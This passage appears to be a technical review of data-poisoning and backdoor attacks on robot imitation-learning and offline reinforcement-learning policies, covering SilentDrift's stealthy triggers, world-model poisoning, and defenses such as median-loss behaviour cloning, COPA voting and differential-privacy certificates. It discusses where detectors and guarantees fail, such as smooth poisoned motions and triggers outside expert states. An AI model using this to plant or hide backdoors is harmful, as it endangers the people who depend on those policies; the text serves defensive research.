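In *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time after small, smooth changes to under 2% of the data, and the policy completed 95.3% of tasks when nobody used the trigger. Xu, Shang and colleagues argue that the changes are hard to detect because the movements stay smooth and look natural to people. A check for jerky motion would miss them. GiB might do better, because the attack ends in a near miss and GiB's distance is sensitive to small deviations at the moment of a grasp. A direct test would give the attacker a copy of the detector to practise on.

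A test can be useful even when it detects no attacks, because evading it limits what the attacker can do. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks on world models, which learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their training data records a state twice, as the result of one step and as the start of the next. In the basic attack, the attacker changes only the first copy, so the two contradict each other. Changing both removes the contradiction, but it also made the attack weaker. Checking that the copies match would therefore force an attacker who wants to avoid detection to accept a weaker effect. Imitation learning may not show the same loss, and a clean-label mark creates no such contradiction.

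### Training on the median loss

Training can be made less sensitive to any bad data that gets through. Liu, Tang and colleagues took this approach in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022). They assume that an attacker may replace any fraction ε < 1/2 of the state-action pairs with arbitrary values, and the learner doesn't try to find out which pairs were replaced.

Ordinary behaviour cloning minimises the mean loss, which a few extreme values can dominate. If three batches of data have average losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 9, the mean is about 3.2 but the median is 0.3. The method, Robust Behavior Cloning, therefore splits the N pairs at random into batches of b pairs and looks for the policy

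π̂ = arg min over π of max over π′ of medianⱼ [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)]

Here ℓⱼ(π) is the average of −ln π(a | s) over batch j. The rival policy π′ is the one that beats π by the most on the median batch, so the learner looks for a policy that no rival can beat by much.

The batch size b must be at most 1/(3ε). There are then at least 3εN batches and εN corrupted pairs, so even if every corrupted pair is in a different batch, at least two thirds of the batches are clean. With ε = 0.05, a batch can hold six pairs. With ε = 0.2 it can hold only one, and above ε = 1/3 the condition can't be met, although the definition allows corruption up to one half.

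The guarantee assumes a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With high probability,

J(expert) − J(π̂) ≤ O( 1/(1 − κ)² × √( ln(|Π|/δ)/N + τ ) )

where J is the expected return, κ is the discount on later rewards, δ sets the probability that the bound fails, and τ is the value of the objective when training stops. The first term under the root shrinks as N grows, at the same rate as for ordinary cloning on clean data. But τ includes a part of order ε that more data doesn't remove. The factor in front is also large. With κ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, while 1/(1 − κ)² is 10,000. Unless the hidden constant is small, τ has to be below about 0.0001 before the bound tells anyone anything.

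The robust version of cloning did better in experiments than the bound would suggest. Liu, Tang and colleagues tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, using 60,000 state-action pairs and replacing up to 20% of the actions with random or extreme ones. Ordinary cloning failed badly, while the robust version nearly matched cloning on clean data. With 15% corruption, it came similarly close on datasets of 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. The corrupted pairs were scattered at random, which suits a method that relies on most of the data being correct.

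A corrupted segment is harder to handle. In the earlier example, an attacker alters the first 75 of 250 steps in 60% of demonstrations. This corrupts 18% of the pairs, so each batch can hold only one pair. A policy that acts correctly throughout and one that follows the altered actions in those 75 steps differ on only 30% of the pairs. The difference in loss is 0 on the other 70%, so the median difference is also 0 and the objective is the same for both policies. The practical algorithm, which takes each training step on the batch with the median difference, might still favour one of them, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect it to favour the right one.

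Backdoors fall outside the guarantee for a different reason. The proof bounds the policy's average error over the states that the expert visits. If the expert never encounters the trigger, a policy can match the expert in all those states and still respond to the trigger. The actions paired with marked images are also easy to predict once the policy has learned the link, so their loss is low and there is no reason to exclude them when taking the median.

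### Certified bounds

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a method for offline reinforcement learning with discrete actions, offers a guarantee that does cover triggers. It assigns each demonstration to one of u groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that demonstration, trains a separate policy on each group, and chooses every action by a vote among the policies. Adding or removing one demonstration therefore affects only one policy. Altering one counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may go to another group.

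K changes can therefore switch at most K votes, and each switch reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the lead is more than 2K, the action can't change. For example, if 35 of 50 policies vote to fire the main engine and 15 vote to do nothing, the lead is 20, so the action is safe against up to nine changes.

This holds for any particular state, including one that contains a trigger. If an attacker added three poisoned episodes to a task with discrete actions, as many as in the smolVLA experiment, a lead of seven votes would guarantee the same action whatever the episodes contained. The drawback is that each policy trains on very little data, only six or seven episodes when 323 are split among 50 policies. The vote also gives no protection if an attacker puts a small mark in a few images of every demonstration, because every group then contains the mark. COPA counts altered demonstrations,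 so a recording with one altered step counts as much as one altered throughout.

Wu and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the total reward by searching every path the possible votes allow. This search requires a deterministic task. They tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a highway driving task. More groups gave stronger guarantees. Pooling votes over several recent steps helped in Freeway, where the right action rarely changes from one step to the next, but often weakened the guarantees for single actions in the other two tasks.

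A later method tolerates far more corruption. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise during training so that no record can have much influence on the policy. This technique, differential privacy, usually serves to hide personal data. If returns lie between 0 and B, the guarantee is

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−p) × (J(clean) − Bδ)

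where p and δ limit how much a given number of changed records can affect the outcome of training. With p = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the policy keeps at least 61% of its clean return. In their experiments, they could guarantee a loss of no more than half with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The clean return in the formula is that of a policy trained with the same noise, so it leaves out whatever performance the noise itself costs.

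Unlike COPA, the method works with continuous actions and in tasks that involve chance. It also gives separate guarantees for corruption during recording and for edits to a stored file. Liu, Cullen and colleagues count the first by the demonstration and the second by the step, so editing three steps of a stored recording counts as three changes.
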